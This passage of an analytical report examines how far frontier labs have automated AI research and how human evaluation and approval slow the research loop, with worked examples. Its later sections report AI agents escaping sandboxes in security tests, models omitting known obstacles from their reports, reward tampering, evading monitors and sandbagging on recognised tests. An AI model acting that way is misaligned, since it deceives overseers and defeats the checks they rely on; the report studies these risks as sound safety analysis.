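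| Research evaluation | 5 | AI systems |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 2 | Nobody; the output is evidence |
| Safety review | 2 | A safety committee |
| Approval for internal use | 2 | The safety committee |
| Approval for release | 2 | Company leadership |

Forecasters can look mainly at the first three rows to judge when progress will speed up, while regulators can check the right-hand column to see whether people can still stop a model. The table also separates ability from authority. Better AI would raise the ratings, but people would lose their authority only if the right-hand column changed.

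A yes-or-no answer can also miss a large change that happens before the answer becomes yes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Yet in August, Anthropic had not rated any of its research and development as fully autonomous.

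### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Forecasters often predict when AI will automate AI research by extrapolating things that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks AI can complete. In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed tracking the research work itself. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) presents their first attempt to list everything researchers at a frontier laboratory do.

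The name comes from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks each involves. Economists use it to estimate which jobs AI will affect, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. The closest job to a frontier AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed under it, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

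Denain, Kwon and Ho used existing literature and brainstorming to compile more than sixty tasks and grouped them into six categories. The middle column below follows OpenAI's summary of the categories. The right-hand column is an inference about where testing and approval would fit.

| Category | What it covers | Where testing or approval might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether to continue a training run |
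| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning an evaluation |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing test questions and the code that scores answers |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Running the tests; putting a model into service |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Interpreting test results |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Reporting results and decisions |

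Evaluation therefore appears in most of the list, which supports the argument that nobody can do AI research without it. Release approval has no obvious place there. In Epoch AI's post, "Run" includes deploying AI systems to the public, but its three subcategories are monitoring runs, operating hardware and keeping the service reliable. All three are technical work, separate from the decision to release.

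The full list of tasks and ratings is in a companion document. The post itself doesn't mention safety review, release approval or red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) by name, and none of the three has its own category.

Epoch AI's team rated how far current AI systems automate each task:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All the work |
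| 1 | Occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, much as before |
| 2, "assists" | Noticeably speeds up or improves parts of the task | Most of the work, and review of everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and put the parts together |
| 4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct its course and approve its outputs |
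| 5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

The team calls its ratings "quite subjective" and asks AI researchers to correct the list. It published the proposal in Epoch AI's newsletter for more informal work, which gives the writers' views rather than the organisation's. But within three months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had used parts of the proposal to report on their own research.

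### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes measuring how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. For the first, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale.

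In August, Anthropic's Claude models worked at the "leads" level for 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at "collaborates" or above and none was fully autonomous, so more than 64 per cent was at "collaborates", where people still make the decisions and direct the work closely.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. The number of records a piece of work produces may not reflect how much it matters. A decision to release a model might produce one short message, while the coding before it produced thousands. If each record counted equally, the decision would hardly affect the index.

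Neither Mint nor Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains how Anthropic weighted different kinds of work, or whether the total included safety review and release decisions. The 26 per cent could therefore describe research in the narrow sense or most of the path to release. Anthropic appears to count safety research in its computing figures. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of that used for the AI-driven part. But safety research is different from deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Raj also reports Anthropic's warning that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power.

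Anthropic's description of level 5 is more helpful because it includes testing and deployment in full autonomy. As Mint reports it, an AI system at this level would identify a problem, determine what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. The meaning of "deploy" is less clear. If adding a better training method to the next model is enough, the hypothetical laboratory reaches level 5 for its algorithmic work. If the solution is a new model and deploying it means giving it to staff or customers, the human approvals keep the laboratory below level 5.

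The oversight figures come closer to showing who has authority. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or over 21,000. Another system examined the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reached people. Anthropic leaves most decisions about individual actions to automated systems, but people decide whether to train or release a model. A table like the one for the hypothetical laboratory would need separate rows for these two kinds of authority.

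### OpenAI's classification of its agents' work

OpenAI used Epoch AI's six categories of work, but not its levels, to classify the tokens (small pieces of text) that its coding agents generated. In January 2026, most of the tokens were for writing research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

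OpenAI says that its staff set research priorities, but the small fraction of agent tokens spent on planning does not show that people still did nearly all the planning. The token figures cover only the agents' work. A plan may need only a page of text, so an agent that made every strategic decision at the company could still produce far fewer planning tokens than coding tokens. The fraction could be just as small if agents only tidied up plans that people had written.

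The measure has a similar problem with approval, because an AI system can write "approved" in a single token whether it examined the model thoroughly or hardly at all.

### How the percentage changes with the method

Suppose a list has 60 tasks, and AI does 54 of them at level 5 in the hypothetical laboratory. The other six are evaluation and approval tasks at level 2. If every task counts equally, AI has automated 90 per cent of the list. Someone who thinks the six tasks lie outside research and development would exclude them and get 100 per cent. Both percentages are based on the same ratings, and they differ only because the first is a share of 60 tasks and the second a share of 54.

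The 90 per cent also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If its compilers split each of the six human tasks in two, the figure falls to 54 out of 66, or about 82 per cent, and if they combine the six into one, it rises to 54 out of 55, or about 98 per cent. Epoch AI's team split a task when AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also went into more detail on work that requires research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about it. This makes the list more informative, but a simple count then gives extra weight to the tasks its compilers looked at most closely.

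Counting hours avoids that problem. Suppose that without AI, the 54 tasks would take people 9,000 hours for each new model and the other six would take 3,000. Then AI has automated 9,000 of 12,000 hours, or 75 per cent. The calculation has to use the hours people would spend without AI, because people in the hypothetical laboratory now spend all their working hours on the six remaining tasks. If it used their current hours, AI would appear to have automated nothing. OpenAI expects a milder version of this in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort.

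Measuring AI agents' share of the work by hours is also difficult. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If agents and people got the same amount done per hour, agents would be doing about 76 per cent of the work. But an agent can spend hours on something that a skilled person would finish quickly. People also had to intervene at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

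A forecaster may care more about delay. Suppose that AI spends 40 days producing a model and people then spend 20 days testing and approving it while research waits. The automated share of the cycle is about 67 per cent. If AI becomes four times as fast, its part takes 10 days but the human part still takes 20, so the automated share falls to about 33 per cent.

| How the work counts | Evaluation and approval | Automated share |
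|---|---|---|
| Every task equally | 6 of 60 tasks | 90% |
| By hours of human work without AI | 3,000 of 12,000 hours | 75% |
| By length of the cycle | 20 of 60 days | 67% |
| By length of the cycle, once AI is four times as fast | 20 of 30 days | 33% |

Leaving out evaluation and approval gives 100 per cent in every row. When they are included, an improvement in AI can make the laboratory look less automated. That is confusing if the aim is to measure automation, but it helps show what holds research up. Something similar has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that do not get faster limit the speed of the whole.

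The figures for delay also assume that research stops during review. If reviewers did most of their work during training and added only two days at the end, the automated share of the original cycle would be 40 out of 42 days, or about 95 per cent. Two laboratories with the same AI and reviewers could therefore get very different results if they scheduled the work differently.

### Human approval within the scale

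Epoch AI's scale is meant to describe how much of the work AI does, but its levels also depend on who has authority over that work. A person "approves outputs" at level 4, and people do little or nothing at level 5, so a company that requires human approval of every output stays at level 4 however good its AI becomes.

In the worked example, 54 tasks are at level 5 because people approve only the finished model. If the company started to require a signature on the output of each task, and the reviewers always signed without changing anything, all 54 tasks would fall to level 4 on a literal reading. The share at level 5 would drop from 90 per cent to zero, even though the AI systems were still doing the same work.

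Level 4 also covers very different amounts of human help. An agent counts as "leading" whether it needs several corrections before it produces anything useful or gets everything right and only needs a person's approval. Anthropic's 26 per cent could include a good deal of either kind of work, and the figure could stay the same even if people corrected agents much less often.

A better method would rate the work separately from the final approval, record who gives that approval, and count how often people change or reject what the AI did. OpenAI's figures on human intervention are a step in this direction, but they wouldn't show whether a reviewer who changed nothing had understood the work.

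Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using several measures together because, they argue, existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research or what follows from it. One measure they propose is the capital share of spending on AI research and development, which is roughly the fraction spent on things like computing power rather than people. This would track the replacement of labour without anyone having to rate each task. But it would be a poor measure of who holds authority, because a few executives could have the power to veto every model, and their salaries would still be tiny compared with the cost of a training run.

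### Tasks that matter more than their share

If 59 of 60 tasks are at level 5, AI has automated about 98 per cent of them. That percentage is the same whether the last task is writing a summary for colleagues or deciding if the next model is safe to train. Averaging the levels is even more misleading. In the original example the average is 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that people barely matter in the laboratory, even though they can reject every model it makes.

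Epoch AI's team recognises part of this problem. They write that turning the list into a forecast would require knowing which tasks AI must automate before progress takes off. Some tasks may never need automating. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, for example, but AI systems might share what they know in other ways. Future systems might even make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list based on today's work would miss what mattered.

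Automation also creates new tasks for people. A laboratory that runs many agents may need staff to investigate the most worrying of 100,000 flagged transcripts each week, work that a laboratory with only a handful of agents has little need for. A fixed list of tasks omits this new human work and so overstates automation. If the list's compilers keep adding tasks, figures from different years are not comparable. They could publish one figure for the original tasks and another for the current tasks, but few readers would look past the headline number.

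People sometimes need a yes or no, for example to settle a forecasting question or apply a law. A step-by-step description can provide one if they agree beforehand which rows matter. The hypothetical laboratory would pass under the narrow definition of research, which requires level 5 in the first three rows of its table, but would fail under a broader definition requiring that no person could block internal use. The choice of definition is as contestable as before, but it is visible, and a reader who disagrees can apply another rule to the same table.

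### Checking the ratings

A detailed description is useful only if the ratings are reliable, and at present they come mostly from the companies. Surveying staff is one alternative to using AI raters, but METR had doubts about that too. In its May review, it concluded that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing and level of detail of the questions, and earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

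Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor measures such as the index. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and could check a sample of the ratings against the original records and see which tasks the total included.

Publishing what outside assessors find may be harder. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to remove non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to thezvi, the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to weight each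 step by the delay it causes.

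## Whether human evaluation and approval slow the research loop

A step-by-step record shows who does each part of the work, but forecasters also need to know how long human evaluation and approval delay the research loop. If the delay is short, automation will speed up progress whether or not testing and approval count as research and development. If it is long, a laboratory could automate all its algorithmic work and still produce new models only a few times faster than before.

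### Amdahl's law and a 100-day cycle

Amdahl's law, from computing, gives how much the slower parts of a process limit its overall speed. If work that took a fraction p of the original time becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. However large s gets, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p).

A hypothetical laboratory takes 100 days to get from one model to the next. It spends 80 days on algorithmic work, 15 on human evaluation and review, and 5 on approval. The steps run in sequence, and the new model cannot help with research until it is approved. AI systems then take over the algorithmic work and do it ten times as fast.

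| Arrangement | Algorithmic work | Evaluation and review | Approval | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 80 days | 15 days | 5 days | 100 days | 1 |
| AI does the algorithmic work | 8 days | 15 days | 5 days | 28 days | 3.6 times |
| AI also does the evaluation and review | 8 days | 1.5 days | 5 days | 14.5 days | 6.9 times |
| People do a short check, and full review runs in parallel | 8 days | 2 days | None in the loop | 10 days | 10 times |

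In the second row, the 20 days that people take make up 71 per cent of the cycle. If the algorithmic work took no time, the cycle would still last 20 days, so faster research alone cannot make this laboratory more than five times as fast. Handing evaluation and review to AI raises that limit to 20 times, because only the five days of approval remain.

In the last row, people spend two days checking that the model is safe enough for internal research. The full review and the release decision then take place while the AI systems start work on the next model. This schedule shortens the loop more than automating the reviewers' work does, even though people still do all the reviewing. Some of the gain doesn't depend on AI, since the same schedule would have cut the original cycle from 100 days to 82.

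The example assumes that AI can speed up all 80 days of algorithmic work, which is optimistic because the speed of the chips limits how quickly a training run can finish. If 30 of the 80 days were a training run that AI could not shorten, the cycle would take 55 days with full human review and 37 with the short check. The short check would then make the loop about 1.5 times as fast, compared with 2.8 times in the original example, where it cut the cycle from 28 days to 10. Shortening human review therefore speeds up research less when more of the cycle is spent waiting for chips. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

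Human review can also save time by keeping a faulty model from spoiling later research. In this example, if every successful cycle brings the same improvement, the 10-day loop produces improvements faster than the 28-day loop unless faults that only the full review would have caught ruin more than about 64 per cent of its cycles. This compares only speed, and some faults would do much more harm than wasting ten days.

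### Where the loop closes

A model can help build its successor, completing the research loop, as soon as staff can use it. Evaluation or approval required before training or internal use can therefore lengthen every cycle by the full time it takes, but company leaders can spend months deciding on a public release without delaying research.

Claude Mythos Preview, with its 24-hour alignment review, is a real case close to the last row of the table. Staff had access from 24 February, six weeks before the 7 April date on Anthropic's risk report for the model, and researchers used it in the meantime. In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Even so, if staff had been required to wait for the risk report, researchers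 would have gone without that help for six weeks.

Some models may never go through release approval. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20 per cent expected public release. The sample is small, but if the larger group is right, a forecast that counts release approval as part of the research loop may include a step that doesn't happen.

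One drawback of running the full review in parallel, which the table does not show, is that a model can help build its successors before its review ends. In the invented laboratory, the first model enters internal use on day 10, the second on day 20 and the third on day 30. If the full review of the first model starts on day 10 and takes 20 days, it ends on day 30. By then the first model has helped build the second, which has helped build the third. The laboratory can still refuse to release the first model to the public, but it is too late to prevent that model from influencing the next two.

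The reviewers also fall behind, because a team that needs 20 days per model can review only half of the models if a new one arrives every 10 days. The laboratory then has to hire a second team, leave some models without a full review or let the queue grow. If it lets the queue grow and requires a verdict before some later step in research, the reviews delay research again.

A release gate can slow research indirectly by limiting revenue. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which improves the next model. They warn that if progress still depends on more computing power, "even minor frictions in model deployment" will slow revenue growth and further scaling. But they expect economic loops like this one to work more slowly than the research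 loop, and note that laboratories fund most of their spending with outside investment. Delaying a release by a month would therefore probably have little effect on the current research cycle, but a company that never released its best models might find it harder to pay for the chips to train later ones.

### Gates before training and internal use

OpenAI tightened its controls on internal deployment in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two new stages. An Astra model must pass alignment evaluations before internal use, and its use is then restricted for a period before more staff can use it as a coding agent. The card's account of internal deployment doesn't say how long either stage lasts, so an outsider cannot tell whether the wait is closer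 to the invented laboratory's 2 days or its 20.

Other controls pause research only when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's most capable models during training and evaluation with tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

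Research that sets off no alarm doesn't have to wait for anyone. Monitoring does require more computing power, and OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers. In the invented laboratory, the 8 days of algorithmic work would become 9.6 if all of that work consisted of running monitored models on a fixed supply of chips. The extra 1.6 days is much less than a 15-day review would add.

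The gates on training caused longer delays. Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company acknowledged that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

To meet safety requirements, OpenAI's staff had to rebuild research environments, isolate them from the internet and move workloads into them one by one. The resulting delay is the most direct evidence that such requirements can slow research at a frontier laboratory, though people's deliberations may have caused little of it. If AI systems did this engineering quickly, the same requirements might take much less time to meet, but the laboratory would still have to wait for a person to read the results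 and decide.

Companies with similar models can also disagree about whether to pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. In the same week, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted that commitment with Anthropic's position that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Yet Anthropic later postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. That delay is much longer than Mythos Preview's one-day review, so a forecast based on either case alone could be badly wrong.

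The law has begun to cover these earlier stages too. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. However, a company could do much of that without making its researchers wait.

### What happened to code review

Evidence about delays from model approvals is scarce, because laboratories make few of these decisions and publish little about how long they take. Code review is far more common. A programmer submits a change, known as a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it enters the shared code. AI has greatly increased the number of changes, so code review shows what can happen when the work before a human check speeds up but the check does not.

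In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says progress almost certainly did not increase eightfold. Anthropic called human code review "a new bottleneck" rather than the only one, and it also reported that staff had far more new ideas and tools than they could pursue.

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they can merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that having this reviewer check every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so automated review can help even where people still review changes.

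*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, not an AI laboratory, between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged, and ten months later the developers had about reached it. The total volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

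After adjusting for size, changes labelled as written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a merge or rejection than other changes by the same author in the same month. The researchers caution that AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways they could not measure. The company had also begun to approve some changes automatically, so the measured delay is probably too small.

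Human review still did not stop the company from reaching its target, because more and more code skipped it. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure would miss many defects.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern among the people who rely most on agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The typical rate for AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already lower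 in early 2024, at about 50 per cent, so agents do not explain all of the difference.

The interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that volume pushes teams towards automated review, but the study's correlations cannot establish the cause.

This suggests that a forecaster should not treat the 20 days that people take in the hypothetical cycle as fixed. That time may grow as work piles up, or shrink if the company sends less of the work to people. It is easier for a team to let routine code through unread than for a company to stop requiring approval of a new frontier model, and published policy may require that approval. But model reviewers would face the same kind of pressure, and a lot of it if a laboratory produced a new model every ten days.

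### When some tasks remain human

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. Their answer depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 per cent. They calculate the strength of the research loop by multiplying the elasticities around it, from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms. If AI can help with only some parts of research, human labour may become scarce compared with everything else, and more capable AI would then add less and less to progress.

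One of Cunningham and colleagues' examples has the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. A model depends on two algorithms, the total compute is the sum of what each one uses, and AI improves only one of them. Progress speeds up at first, but as the improved algorithm needs less compute, the other accounts for nearly all of the total. They call this a "growth spurt", and it stalls unless AI starts to improve the second algorithm too.

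Human review fits the same formula. At the start of the 100-day example, making algorithmic work 1 per cent faster speeds up the whole cycle by about 0.8 per cent, because that work takes 80 of the 100 days. After the tenfold speed-up it takes only 8 of 28 days, so another 1 per cent adds just 0.29 per cent. Applying the formula to human review goes beyond the paper, whose models don't treat safety review or release approval separately. The paper suggests some tasks might stay human because AI lacks the ability to do them, for example because it has poor research "taste". But a step done by a person has the same effect on the loop's speed whether AI cannot do it or the laboratory will not let it.

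The paper also estimates how strong the loop is now, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On its rough figures, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from AI over a period in which its models rose 16 points, or about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true gain per point is probably further below the threshold, though they also think it has been rising.

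If it does cross the threshold, human evaluation and approval could determine whether the acceleration lasts. Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, said in a research note for METR that they found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they considered and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Those bottlenecks were mostly shortages of data and computing power. A rule that research must wait for a person is different because a company or government can choose to keep it.

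### Computing power after OpenAI restricted Astra

In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, computing power for Astra-class work fell by 59.2 per cent, but a 17.2 per cent rise for other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed before the restriction and roughly a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Restricting one model therefore did not leave many chips idle, and OpenAI has anecdotal reports that researchers redirected the computing power they could no longer use on Astra to other work.

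The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the data also measure what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. If the aim was to slow AI research as a whole, the restriction achieved little by this measure. But OpenAI said it imposed the restriction because of Astra's possible cyber capabilities, and moving work to less capable models does not conflict with keeping a dangerous one in a secure environment.

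The data are much weaker evidence about the speed of research. They cover only one week of reinforcement-learning workloads, and they measure computing power rather than discoveries. Researchers might learn nearly as much from an experiment on a weaker model as from one on Astra, or the results might not carry over. Researchers may also have had more useful experiments waiting in the first week than in the fifth. The starting point was also unusual, because most of the computing power for Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements, so some of the work that stopped may have been safety work.

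On 20 July, OpenAI imposed a wider restriction. It temporarily shut down the service that ran code for training, then restored it with tight limits. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. Researchers could not avoid the restriction by choosing another model because it applied to the environment they all used.

Substitution could also shorten the 28-day cycle in the 100-day example, which assumes that the AI systems do nothing while people spend 20 days reviewing a new model. If the AI systems use the previous model to start work on the next one during the review, they can have it ready before the reviewers finish. One review team could then clear a new model every 20 days, although the AI systems doing the research would always be a generation behind.

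## What human review decides when AI does much of the evaluating

A team that needs 20 days to review each model, when a new one arrives every 10 days, will want AI to do some of the reviewing. OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI for much of this kind of work. If the hypothetical laboratory did the same, its staff might still sign every approval, while AI systems ran the tests, graded the answers and wrote the report that staff read. Human approval would then matter only if people noticed problems that the AI systems missed, or refused models that the AI systems would have passed.

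### What AI already evaluates

Screening agents' actions is the clearest case. Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A person who spent one second on each would need more than 30 years. The monitor blocked very few, but that doesn't show how well it works, because agents may rarely try anything harmful or the monitor may miss most of what they try. To find out, someone would have to check the actions it let through.

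OpenAI built a comparable system, Control Room, before it expanded internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes Control Room as a central monitor that watches the models' tasks and can stop them.

AI also tests the safeguards. While OpenAI's training was paused in September, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services. They used these to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet.

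AI has a weaker record as a grader. In the Vals AI index, even the best automated grader of web applications fell well short of the human reference. Anthropic still used its own models to rate how far AI had taken over its research.

There is some evidence that AI is getting better at research judgement too. In cases that Anthropic selected, Claude Mythos Preview suggested the better next step 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for a model six months older, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The analysis looked at how often models could correct course when people made mistakes, so it probably overstates the models' judgement. A fairer comparison would include cases where the researcher was right and the model would have suggested a worse step.

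In most of these examples, AI produces evidence, and people still decide which tests matter, whether to believe the results and what to do about them. The monitors are an exception because they act on their own assessments, though only of individual actions.

### Shared blind spots

If related models build a system, write its tests and grade its answers, they are more likely to miss the same faults, because they may have learned from the same data or from graders with the same weaknesses.

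In a hypothetical example, an AI tester examines models that contain 100 serious faults in total and misses 10. A second reviewer then looks for the same faults.

| Second reviewer | Misses out of all 100 faults | Misses out of the tester's 10 | Faults nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated AI model | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A related AI model | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| A person who examines the original evidence | 30 | 3 | 3 |
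| A person who reads only the tester's report | At least 10 | 10 | 10 |

The person who examines the original evidence misses three times as many faults as the related model does. Yet only half as many faults get past both the tester and the reviewer when that person is the reviewer, because the person's mistakes are independent of the tester's. A much weaker reviewer can therefore be more useful than a strong one that makes the same mistakes as the tester. The person who reads only the report catches no additional faults, because the report omits the ones the tester missed.

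Reports by AI systems can also omit problems the systems have detected. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, in a section called "Blocker Deception", that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller relative, GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work to users. If such a model hit a technical problem while running an evaluation and didn't mention it, a reviewer could mistake an incomplete test for one that ran without problems.

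In the same document, OpenAI considers worse possibilities, in which a model corrupts research that later decisions rely on. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, quotes this passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model could change evaluation code or results, generate unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. OpenAI notes that these actions could look ordinary and cause no immediate harm. If they got past automated checks and human review, they could weaken the safety measures for future models.

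Training a model with a bad grader can also create faults that later graders have to find. Anthropic checked the environments in which it trains its production models and flagged over 10 per cent for problems such as broken tasks and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. It then trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible or had already occurred. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that in simulated tests this model tampered with its own reward function, evaded monitoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

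Anthropic deliberately concentrated the bad environments in this experiment, and several of its public models did not misbehave as much. But the experiment shows how a fault could spread if a laboratory used a model like this to design its next training environments, because the model might not flag a grader that rewards cheating.

None of this means that people should go back to evaluating everything by hand. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that companies monitor agents more continuously than anyone could monitor human staff. More capable systems may also make fewer errors than people. The example supports using reviewers who make different errors from one another, and a laboratory could get some of that benefit by using another developer's model.

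### Tests that models recognise

A different reviewer doesn't help if the evidence is misleading, which can happen when a model detects that it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a task, in this case one whose results could lead to restrictions.

OpenAI reported more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects monitoring the reasoning to lose most of its value.

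Mowshowitz also thinks the best explanation for the biology results is that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized that it was being evaluated and held back, whether or not it chose to. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own high-level tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz's explanation is possible, but the results could also differ because the evaluators used different tests, and a model can improve at some biological tasks while getting worse at others. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the model the same tasks in a setting that it took for ordinary work.

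To forecast misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated the model's deployment on internal coding traffic. Realistic tasks should be harder for a model to distinguish from real ones, though the next model may detect a simulation that works today.

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a human tester and an AI grader will see the same good behaviour and may both pass the model. In the invented example, the person who examined the original evidence would then be no more independent than the related model. Having people run the evaluations therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check unless they also have evidence from outside the tests, such as records of how the model behaved when staff used it.

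### The "Automation collapse" argument

Some laboratories hope that AI will do much of the research on how to make AI safe, with people checking that the results work. An essay called *Automation collapse* argues that checking results by experiment leaves people with much the same safety work as before. It compares three ways to divide the work:

- People write the overall safety method, and AI systems fill in the details.
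- AI systems devise the method, and people judge it by testing the models it produces.
- AI systems devise the method, and people check the method and the reasoning behind it as well as the test results.

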